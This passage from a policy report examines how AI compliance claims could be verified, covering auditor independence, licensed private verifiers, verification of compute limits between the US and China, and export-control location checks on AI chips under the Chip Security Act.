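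Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and excluding those with ties to the developer might leave only one or two. Evaluators also have different skills, so a lottery might assign experts in AI deception to assess a biological risk. Developers would object to opening their systems to an evaluator they hadn't chosen and didn't trust with trade secrets. The letter on embedded evaluators suggests a partial substitute, in which several groups get the same access as the company's own safety staff. A developer would then gain less from winning over any one group.

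Duflo and colleagues explain why each reform is weak by itself. Higher pay without re-checks leaves room for side payments. Re-checks without random assignment still give auditors a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

### Checking the checkers

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and had ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies in the US, inspects their work and fines them. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors look for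 riskier audits, so the figure overstates the general rate, but it is high for an industry that had been under inspection for two decades. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, because Congress didn't adopt mandatory rotation.

An equivalent body for AI would need inspectors who know as much as the evaluators, and the evaluators are already short of staff. Zero-knowledge proofs could help because anyone with the right program can re-check one in seconds, whereas re-checking a reading in Gujarat meant sending engineers to a factory. The inspectors could leave the arithmetic to the program and spend their time on whether the proof covered the right model, a fair test and the components that matter.

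### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed a proposal for regulatory markets with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government would set outcomes that AI products must achieve, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private organisations to check whether they do. Companies would have to buy this service but could choose which licensed organisation to use. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of the idea and calls these bodies independent verification organisations, the term California adopted for its voluntary scheme. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, competition between them would drive a "race to the top", since each would try to offer better tests.

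The FRONTIER Act would make this compulsory for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026). The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence and capacity. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

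Competition improves the tests only if customers gain from strict ones. Fathom's list of incentives includes legal protection, which a company would get from any licensed verifier, so the company would prefer a lenient one. Insurance is a better incentive, because an insurer loses money when a verifier is careless. Fathom also reports that demand for independent assurance isn't yet strong enough and that investors are hesitant.

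The government could correct this by withdrawing licences from verifiers with bad results, but the worst results are rare. If each of ten developers had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in a given year, the first catastrophe would take about ten years on average, far too long to wait to learn which verifier is careless. The government would have to judge verifiers by near misses and repeated tests, so it would still need a body with its own inspectors. Hadfield's approach has a much better chance of working for frequent harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help.

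Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also objects that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. But Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. The Gujarat trial gives both some support, since the law there had required audits for 13 years before anyone made honest audits profitable.

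A shortage of verifiers could also make the licence a barrier to new developers. Amuse on X imagines a system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so a new developer runs out of money while waiting. Licensing more verifiers would shorten the queue but would also give every developer more chances to find a lenient one.

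## Testing a compliance tool against a rival state

Licences, levies and the random assignment of auditors all depend on a government that can give orders to both the AI company and the people who check it. No authority has that power over both the United States and China. A tool that satisfies a regulator may therefore fail when the two countries use it to check each other, even if its makers built it carefully.

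Suppose a developer tells Illinois that it trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 that would make it a frontier developer. No rule requires it to prove this, but it wants to end an inquiry by the attorney general. It hands over a log of the training run, attestations from the rented Nvidia chips that identify the training software, a program that recounts the operations from the log, and the cloud company's bills for the chip time.

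Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed that neither country would train a model using 10^26 or more operations, and each offered the other the same package as proof. No such agreement exists, but six questions test how well the package would work.

| Question | Illinois and a developer | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Who physically holds the machines? | A cloud company, or the developer in a building that a court can open | The state making the claim |
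| Who made the chip and controls its root of trust? | Nvidia, which gains little by helping a customer lie | A company that must obey one of the two governments |
| Can the prover run undeclared compute? | Some, but it would leave invoices and witnesses | Yes, with a government's help in hiding it |
| What backs the proof up? | Court orders, fines and employees who can talk | Spies, informants and the threat to leave the agreement |
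| What secrets would checking expose? | Trade secrets, to people with a duty to keep them | Trade and military secrets, to a competitor |
| What does one missed violation cost? | One company escapes an audit, perhaps for a year | One country may secretly pull ahead of the other |

### Who holds the machines

The developer in Illinois rented its chips, so it would need the cloud company's help to tamper with them, and the cloud company would risk losing other customers. A developer with its own data centre would have more opportunity to tamper, but it would risk lawsuits and expensive equipment to avoid an audit that costs about $1 million.

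A state trying to defeat a compliance tool controls the building, the guards and the power supply, and it can give a team of specialists years to work on the attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid the rules mostly attack through software, and the security features on current high-end chips could in principle stop them. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some hardware. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and study it. Nvidia designed the protections on its H100 chip to keep cloud customers' data separate, and Harack and colleagues note that it didn't intend them to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have already published physical attacks that defeat commercial protected processors.

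Ansari points out that altering chips one at a time is impractical when there are thousands of them. This helps the verifier, because hiding a large amount of training compute involves many chips. Suppose a country used 2 × 10^26 operations and declared only 9 × 10^25, hiding 55 per cent of the work. If it had to alter every chip that did the hidden work, inspectors who took apart five randomly chosen chips would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Ansari therefore thinks hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof against states, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later. He compares this to the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

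However, a country that could extract the signing key from one chip could use it to sign false messages without altering the others. The sample would then show nothing wrong.

### Whose chip it is

Illinois can accept Nvidia's signature because Nvidia gains very little by helping one customer avoid an audit. The Chinese government would have less reason to trust it, because an American company, subject to American law, would be vouching for an American data centre. Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. If it used Nvidia chips instead, Washington might trust the signatures more, but China would still have physical control of the machines. Beijing might also wonder what else the chips could report to Nvidia.

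Neither side can settle the matter by examining the other's chips. According to Harack and colleagues, an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and every known way of imaging them destroys the chip. Nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in a sample doesn't rule it out in the rest. The verifier could watch the chips being made, but the designers and factories would refuse because the process contains their most valuable trade secrets. Ansari considers a hidden change to a whole production run a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips.

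Harack and colleagues therefore propose putting purpose-built checking equipment outside the AI chip, for example in the network. This equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory or build it in a form that both can inspect. They think focused work might produce it in as little as several months. They would also use the protected areas that some Nvidia chips already have. If a country used both methods, each of its claims would rest on two separate roots of trust, and it would have to defeat both to cheat.

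Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take the idea of network equipment further. They describe a gateway through which all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would pass:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message in which a sender could most easily hide information.
2. It computes fingerprints of the contents and sends only these to the other country. The operator of the data centre keeps the full data.
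3. Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Programs there re-run the declared work and check that it produces the same data.

If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random picks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The fingerprints travel along an optical fibre fitted with a splitter, a passive component that diverts part of the light. The splitter lets the operator confirm that its rival receives only fingerprints, but not interfere with them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to its own and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

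The gateway would make it hard to move a secretly trained model out of the building, but it wouldn't count operations or stop a secret training run inside. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for data centres that answer customers' questions, and they assume that somebody else is monitoring the site for other connections. They acknowledge that a dishonest operator could hide some information in legitimate traffic. Nobody has built the device yet. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, so one well-funded institute could find out whether the design works.

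### Compute that nobody declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, divides verification into parts. The verifier has to check that the declared work follows the rules and that known data centres did no undeclared work. It also has to check that nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

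In Illinois, a regulator can rely heavily on ordinary business records to check for undeclared training. If a developer secretly trained a model on another 10,000 chips, somebody sold or rented it the chips, somebody supplied the electricity, and the payments went through its accounts. A rival government, however, can buy chips from a secret budget and put them on a military base.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, a government could perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months at a site near the limit of reliable detection.

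A hidden site with 10,000 chips would hold a very small part of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The hidden site would hold about 0.2 per cent of these untraced chips. Epoch has also identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world total, though it was looking only for large ones.

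Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. As training becomes more efficient, a violation needs fewer chips, and a small site is harder to tell apart from an ordinary building.

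Harack and colleagues account for this problem in two of their four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to split training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. When 10^26 becomes too high a threshold, Illinois can amend its law, but two rival governments would have to renegotiate their agreement, and a lower limit would extend it to smaller sites that are harder to find.

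In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. This is easier because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could use today's methods to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Searching for hidden sites would then matter only for chips made before the agreement began. But hundreds of thousands of those chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

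### What stands behind the proof

The attorney general of Illinois doesn't have to rely on the developer's package. If something looks wrong, the state can sue, and a court can order the company to produce documents and its staff to testify. Employees can resign and talk to a lawyer or a journalist, though the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October may make some of them hesitate. The fines are small for a company of this size, but a developer that lies faces all of these risks at once, so a fairly weak technical proof can be good enough.

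The nearest equivalents between rival states are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues include all three in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* because they have precedents and need little preparation. Their effectiveness is uncertain, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues add that a government could keep anyone who had seen a violation away from interviewers, or staff a secret project only with people it trusted.

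Intelligence agencies may discover a violation that their government can't prove to other countries without risking the source. If the United States published its evidence that China had hidden a training run, it might reveal the agent or intercepted communications that the evidence came from.

No court can fine a great power, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other side leaves the agreement. Two milder measures could help. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with checks as a violation in itself, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. Harack and colleagues describe a way to lock a new model until the checks are complete. The data centre encrypts the model with two keys, one from each country, so neither can read it alone. After the model passes its tests in a facility that both trust, the verifier hands over its key. The lock would give a developer that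 has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model a strong reason to satisfy the verifier quickly, but it works only on models that the developer declares.

### What the checker would learn

In Illinois, an auditor who learns a developer's training methods must keep them secret, and the developer can sue if they leak. A Chinese inspector would pass them to the developer's Chinese competitors. Harack and colleagues also assume, pessimistically, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future agreements may have to cover some of that work in detail, which makes the problem harder.

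A government can let inspectors into its AI data centres at little risk, especially if it keeps secret military equipment out of them. In a post about the Harack report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. For the same reason, inspectors won't learn from a visit which model the machines are training.

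Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Such access may be enough to check a claim about quantity. Suppose inspectors count 2,000 H100 chips at a small site, and cameras confirm that no chips come or go. Even at full speed all year, those chips could perform only about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. The inspectors would know, without seeing any code, that the site couldn't break the limit by itself within a year.

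Several such sites could still pool their work. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else. That link could carry answers to customers' questions, but it would be too slow for efficient training across groups.

Counting chips doesn't work for the largest data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so the verifier would need to know what the chips were doing. Repeated inspection would also take too many people, and Harack and colleagues think it would be infeasible for millions of chips. They would use inspectors for a thorough first check, follow-up visits when equipment changes or suspicion arises, and random visits. The rules would still be long, judging by the 1991 START nuclear treaty,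 whose verification protocol ran to 500 pages.

To check the computing itself, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two countries would build, maintain and guard together. An American developer, for example, would make the same commitments as for a proof of training, and later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site. Programs approved by both countries would then re-run parts of the training and count the operations. The Chinese government would learn only whether the total was below 10^26.

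Illinois doesn't need shared computing infrastructure, because its experts can run the recounting program on their own computer. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues report that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and a site holding both countries' secrets would be an obvious target.

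### The cost of one missed violation

If the developer in Illinois is lying, the state loses an audit worth about $1 million and whatever the auditor would have found, which could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous. But the state can investigate again the following year, and one company's lie doesn't make every other company stop complying.

A compliance tool that is accurate enough for a domestic regulator can be too inaccurate for a treaty with a rival state, because a missed violation can do much more harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 1 unit a year to each country, and that a country would lose 50 units if its rival secretly overtook it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival cheats in a given year and the tool misses one violation in ten, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 50, or 1 unit, which cancels the whole benefit of the agreement.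 A tool that misses one violation in a hundred reduces the expected loss to 0.1 units. If Illinois would lose only 2 units from a missed violation, its expected loss with the less accurate tool and the same chance of cheating is just 0.04 units.

No single tool is likely to be that reliable against a state, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and his co-authors, recommends using six methods together. The methods, which the paper calls layers, are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, as a 10^26 run would. The paper draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

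| Layer | What it could contribute to the 10^26 claim | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Rivals don't trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | A check that the traffic matches the declared training run | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
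| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for the chips' total activity | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden runs or hidden sites | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence of undeclared sites | Other countries can't easily check it |

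If each of six independent layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But a government that staffed a secret project with loyal people might defeat all three layers that depend on people. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection would fall to 94 per cent.

Baker and his co-authors found plausible ways to deal with every technical problem they identified, but concluded that a determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. A verifier starting now would rely mainly on people. If each of the three remaining layers again had an even chance of catching a violation, the overall chance of detection would be between 50 and 88 per cent, depending on how independent the layers were. The working paper has not had formal peer review, and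 these odds are only an illustration. Still, the parties to an agreement that began today would have to accept a fairly high risk of missing a violation.

### How soon better tools could arrive

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they would suit four settings, including domestic regulation and a treaty with its own inspectors. The tools that best suit domestic regulators mostly exist already. They include cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on cloud customers, and software that recognises AI training from a machine's power use and network traffic. Such software has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

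Ansari's core mechanisms for a treaty include counters built into chips, proofs of training, tamper-proof processors that monitor an AI chip, and hardware off-switches. None of these is ready. He also includes physical inspections, which are possible now, and supply-chain controls, which partly exist.

The ratings are one person's reading of the literature, made without consulting a panel of experts, but the pattern is convincing. Most of the ready tools need a cloud company that is independent of the prover and willing to help the regulator. A treaty can't assume that such a company exists in either country.

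Ansari expects the missing mechanisms to take six to eight years, or longer. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. He also thinks governments will lose influence over whether chip makers include the mechanisms at some point between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training spreads across smaller sites. On those estimates, work that began in 2027 would finish between 2033 and 2035, which may be too late.

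Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, largely because they don't want to wait for new chips. Scher and Thiergart also favour external equipment, and think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. So the disagreement about timing is mostly about whether equipment outside the chip can record enough. A network tap records what goes in and out of a chip, but not the work done inside it. Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, and that external devices are better suited to the chips countries already own.

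Scher and Thiergart put more weight on political will. They concede that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but think governments willing to open their data centres to each other could verify many agreements even at short notice. For the 10^26 limit, this seems right for small sites but much less so for the largest. For those, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a crude fallback of switching off any chips whose work the verifier can't check and having inspectors confirm that they stay off. Switching off 100,000 chips would be very expensive, though, and the countries most worth checking would have the most chips to switch off.

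The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry has laid an important foundation for verification, but would be surprised if companies reached the level of security that states demand in arms control, probably because they lack customers for it. Hospitals and banks pay for protection against thieves and dishonest suppliers, but they have no reason to pay for a machine that remains trustworthy when a foreign government owns the building, employs the guards and has years to study the hardware.

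### What carries over

Several parts of the Illinois package would be just as useful between Washington and Beijing.

The procedure of commitments and random checks would hardly change. The odds of catching a lie depend on the sample size and are the same whether a state official or a foreign inspector picks the sample.

The log format would also carry over, including its rules for counting operations on 8-bit numbers and for adding the operations used to train an earlier model that the developer built on. Two governments could argue about these rules for months. If auditors and developers had already used one version for several years, negotiators could start from it, and the governments could adopt it without trusting each other.

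The recounting program would carry over to an agreement with China if its source code were public, because Chinese engineers could read it and build their own copy. Harack and colleagues recommend open development for this reason, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, since even a great power working alone might miss one. Years of commercial use would expose many ordinary faults, but wouldn't test the program against attempts by a government to defeat it.

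Trained people may be a domestic market's most important contribution to verification between states, because so few engineers now work in that field. If the market gave another 100 people experience of running compliance checks, a future inspectorate would have far more staff to choose from. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and engineers from rival states could begin similar work sooner if they already knew the same methods.

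The chip maker's keys would not be enough between rival states, at least for sensitive work. Each government would want a root of trust that the other couldn't control, so the attestations in the log would have to come from new hardware, such as the equipment that Harack and colleagues want the two sides to build together.

The package would also do little to expose undeclared compute. Illinois can rely on bills, bank records and court orders, and a developer can't change other companies' records. But the cloud company's bills would be very weak evidence for a rival government, because a state that wanted to hide a training run could order the company to falsify them to match its account.

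## Writing requirements that also serve agreements between states

Most of the requirements discussed so far apply to companies that a court can reach, but American export controls also have to work against a foreign state. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced AI chips companies may export and to whom, and tries to keep the best ones out of China. A smuggler's customer may be a Chinese company with government support, and no American court can order a search of its buildings. Tools built for export control therefore have to withstand an adversary much like the one in an agreement between rival states.

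### Where the chips are, who has them and what they do

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. Each method checks where a chip is (its end location), who has it (its end user) or what that user does with it (its end use). The table gives the paper's ratings of how effective each method would be.

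| Question | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Site inspections, random requests to return chips, measurements of signal delay | Video inspections, video tours directed by an auditor | Checks of shipping documents |
| Who has it? | None | Stricter checks on customers, audits of those checks | None |
| What is it for? | None | Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business |

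Even a site inspection can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group had already shipped the real servers and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

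With random return requests, the inspectors don't have to travel. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a customer with 10,000 chips had secretly resold 1,000 of them, 30 random requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of including a missing one. One American computing centre replaces about 0.45 per cent of such chips every year because of faults. At that rate, the customer would already be replacing 45 chips a year, so 30 requests shouldn't cause much disruption.

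Exporters check end users mostly before the sale, when they search company records for hidden owners. These checks reveal little about what happens after a resale. Nvidia and the server makers are generally liable for a reseller's smuggling only if they knew about it, though the law doesn't let them deliberately avoid finding out.

Checks on end use are the least developed, but an agreement between states would depend on them most, because a limit of 10^26 operations restricts how chips are used rather than where they are. Location checks would still help, because inspectors need to know how many chips a country has to tell whether it has declared them all. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export control to test methods that could later be used to monitor international agreements.

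### How signal delay shows where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and nobody without the key can sign it.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending its question, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore rules out China, but a slow one proves much less, because the network may just be congested.

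Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether chips are in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring buildings holds them.

An operator can easily make a chip look further away by slowing its replies. Making it look closer is harder, but a fast private line can do so if the verifier assumes that replies take the indirect routes of ordinary internet traffic. Someone who takes over a landmark can report false times. A laboratory that extracted a chip's key could also use a machine in Singapore to answer for a chip in China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips and many landmarks near countries with a high smuggling risk.

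The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't track them through shipping and storage. A smuggler can also keep a stolen chip offline. The landmark then gets no reply, which is useful evidence only if a rule sets out what happens to chips that don't respond.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Congress came close to adopting it in early December. Unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably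 become law. But when Eastland wrote, congressional leaders had neither released the final text nor put it to a vote.

The committee's version leaves the method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the bill as requiring a mechanism for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic site audits or inventories would count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because inspections need to be random or at very short notice to catch anyone. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists signed company statements and location signals among the other options. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism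 fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on his account.

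Nvidia already has some of the software. Its Fleet Intelligence service began as an opt-in tool for data-centre operators to track power use and faults. According to Nvidia, a program on each server collects measurements of the chips' configuration, which the chips sign with keys that trace back to Nvidia. Once a day or on demand, Nvidia's verification service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The program is free and open source, and it can't change the server's settings. Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. The technical description covers a chip's identity and integrity but doesn't mention a delay-based location check, which Nvidia has said it is developing.

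On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Three days later, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about its compliance with export controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company hadn't disclosed how it would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be.

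### Who would pay for location checks

Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that writing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the lower yearly figure is more than the combined revenue of about $2 million estimated earlier for sellers of proofs in Illinois and the EU. But the chip makers would spend most of this money on their own engineers and servers. If Nvidia keeps giving the software away, independent sellers will have trouble competing.

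In June, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. They acknowledged that they would profit from it and argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts.

Their argument has some support in the bill. According to the original text of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia can rent out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A licence that arrives three months sooner is worth up to $44 million in rent, so the company would gladly pay for a check that sped up approval. Unlike an audit rule, faster licensing gives the customer a direct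 reason to want strong evidence, as long as BIS approves well-verified customers sooner.

The government's part would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. BIS lacks money and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027 wouldn't fully solve the problem, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out. They also discuss using outside auditors accredited by BIS, though no such scheme exists yet. If exporters chose and paid those auditors, the scheme would need the same safeguards as other markets in which companies hire their own auditors.

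### The H20 and the fear of back doors

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to meet American export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device.

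The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, but mentioned that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking functions. The Chip Security Act was then about two months old. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer soon published a post arguing against building back doors or remote off-switches into them. In August, the press reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

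An American bill that hadn't passed was therefore enough to raise official doubts about a chip on sale in China. The regulator may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chip makers or gaining an advantage in trade talks. But a government can use the argument without believing it, and a compulsory tracking function would make it more convincing.

Nvidia has tried to answer the objection in the design of its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can't disable a chip or change its behaviour, according to TechSpot, and customers install it themselves and can audit it. But publishing the code of one component doesn't remove the fear of a back door, because a Chinese customer would still have to rely on Nvidia for the signing keys, the verification service and future updates to the chip's own software. The service also collects data on power and utilisation, which could show a competitor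 how heavily a company is training models.

Both governments would have to consent to any verification tool used in an agreement. Export controls don't need China's consent, and their success may make China less willing to accept the same tools in an agreement. If Chinese officials first encounter signed location checks as an American method of catching Chinese buyers, they will be less receptive to an American proposal to put the same checks in both countries' data centres.

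### Choices for whoever writes the requirement

A legislator, agency or insurer can write its requirement in several ways that also help with international agreements. The most modest is to accept a proof in place of disclosure, as an EU notified body could do for a model's parameters. This requires little of the authority and doesn't force anyone to buy proofs. But few developers will choose a proof where disclosure is easy, and the authority gives up information that might have revealed a problem nobody had thought to test for. The authority should accept proofs only for claims that a computer can check, and keep its right to inspect if something looks wrong.

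A requirement could also name the adversary that evidence must be secure against. Most ask only for "secure" or "reliable" evidence, so a buyer can't tell a product that resists a careless employee from one that resists a laboratory. The requirement could specify an operator who controls the software, one who also has physical possession of the chip, or one who has a state's help. Sellers would then compete to meet a stated standard. But naming a state as the adversary would make hospitals and banks pay for protection they don't need, and few testers outside governments can tell whether a product meets that standard. It makes more sense for chip exports, where a state may be involved.

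Requiring open designs and more than one root of trust would address part of Beijing's complaint and free American buyers from depending on one chip maker. If each of two independent keys has a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong hands, and a valid message needs both signatures, the chance that someone can forge it falls to 0.25 per cent. But if each key's equipment fails by accident on 1 per cent of days, requiring both raises false alarms among 100,000 chips from 1,000 a day to nearly 2,000. Chip makers would also object to publishing designs that competitors could copy. A second root of trust would help address Beijing's complaint only if its owner were independent of Washington, so it could not be another American company.

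The requirement could also pay for people to attack the tool, since ordinary commercial use won't test whether it can withstand attack by a state. A $10 levy on each of a million exported chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars, would raise $10 million a year, a large sum for a field as small as the one Milton describes. The buyer should choose the attackers, since the manufacturer would have reason to pick ones who won't try hard. Publishing flaws immediately would help smugglers, so the testers would need to give the manufacturer a few months to repair each flaw before publishing it.

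Finally, a requirement can begin with weak evidence and demand stronger evidence on fixed dates. Suppliers can then invest before the demand arrives, as defence contractors did when the Pentagon moved from signed statements to certificates. But legislators often postpone such dates, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act extended the 2025 bill's deadline for basic mechanisms from 180 days to one year, and made it optional to require stronger ones by changing "shall" to "may". A date is more likely to hold if the stronger requirement takes effect automatically unless the agency publishes evidence that no supplier can meet it.

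### One clause in two forms

The two invented clauses below apply to exported AI chips. The weak form is:

> An exporter shall secure every covered chip with a mechanism that allows periodic verification of its location, as far as practicable. A site audit, an inventory or a signed statement from the operator satisfies this requirement.

The strong form is:

> 1. The Bureau shall send each covered chip location requests at random times, on average once a day, and the chip shall return a signed reply to each.
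> 2. If a chip gives no valid reply for 14 days, the Bureau shall treat it as diverted until the exporter shows where it is.
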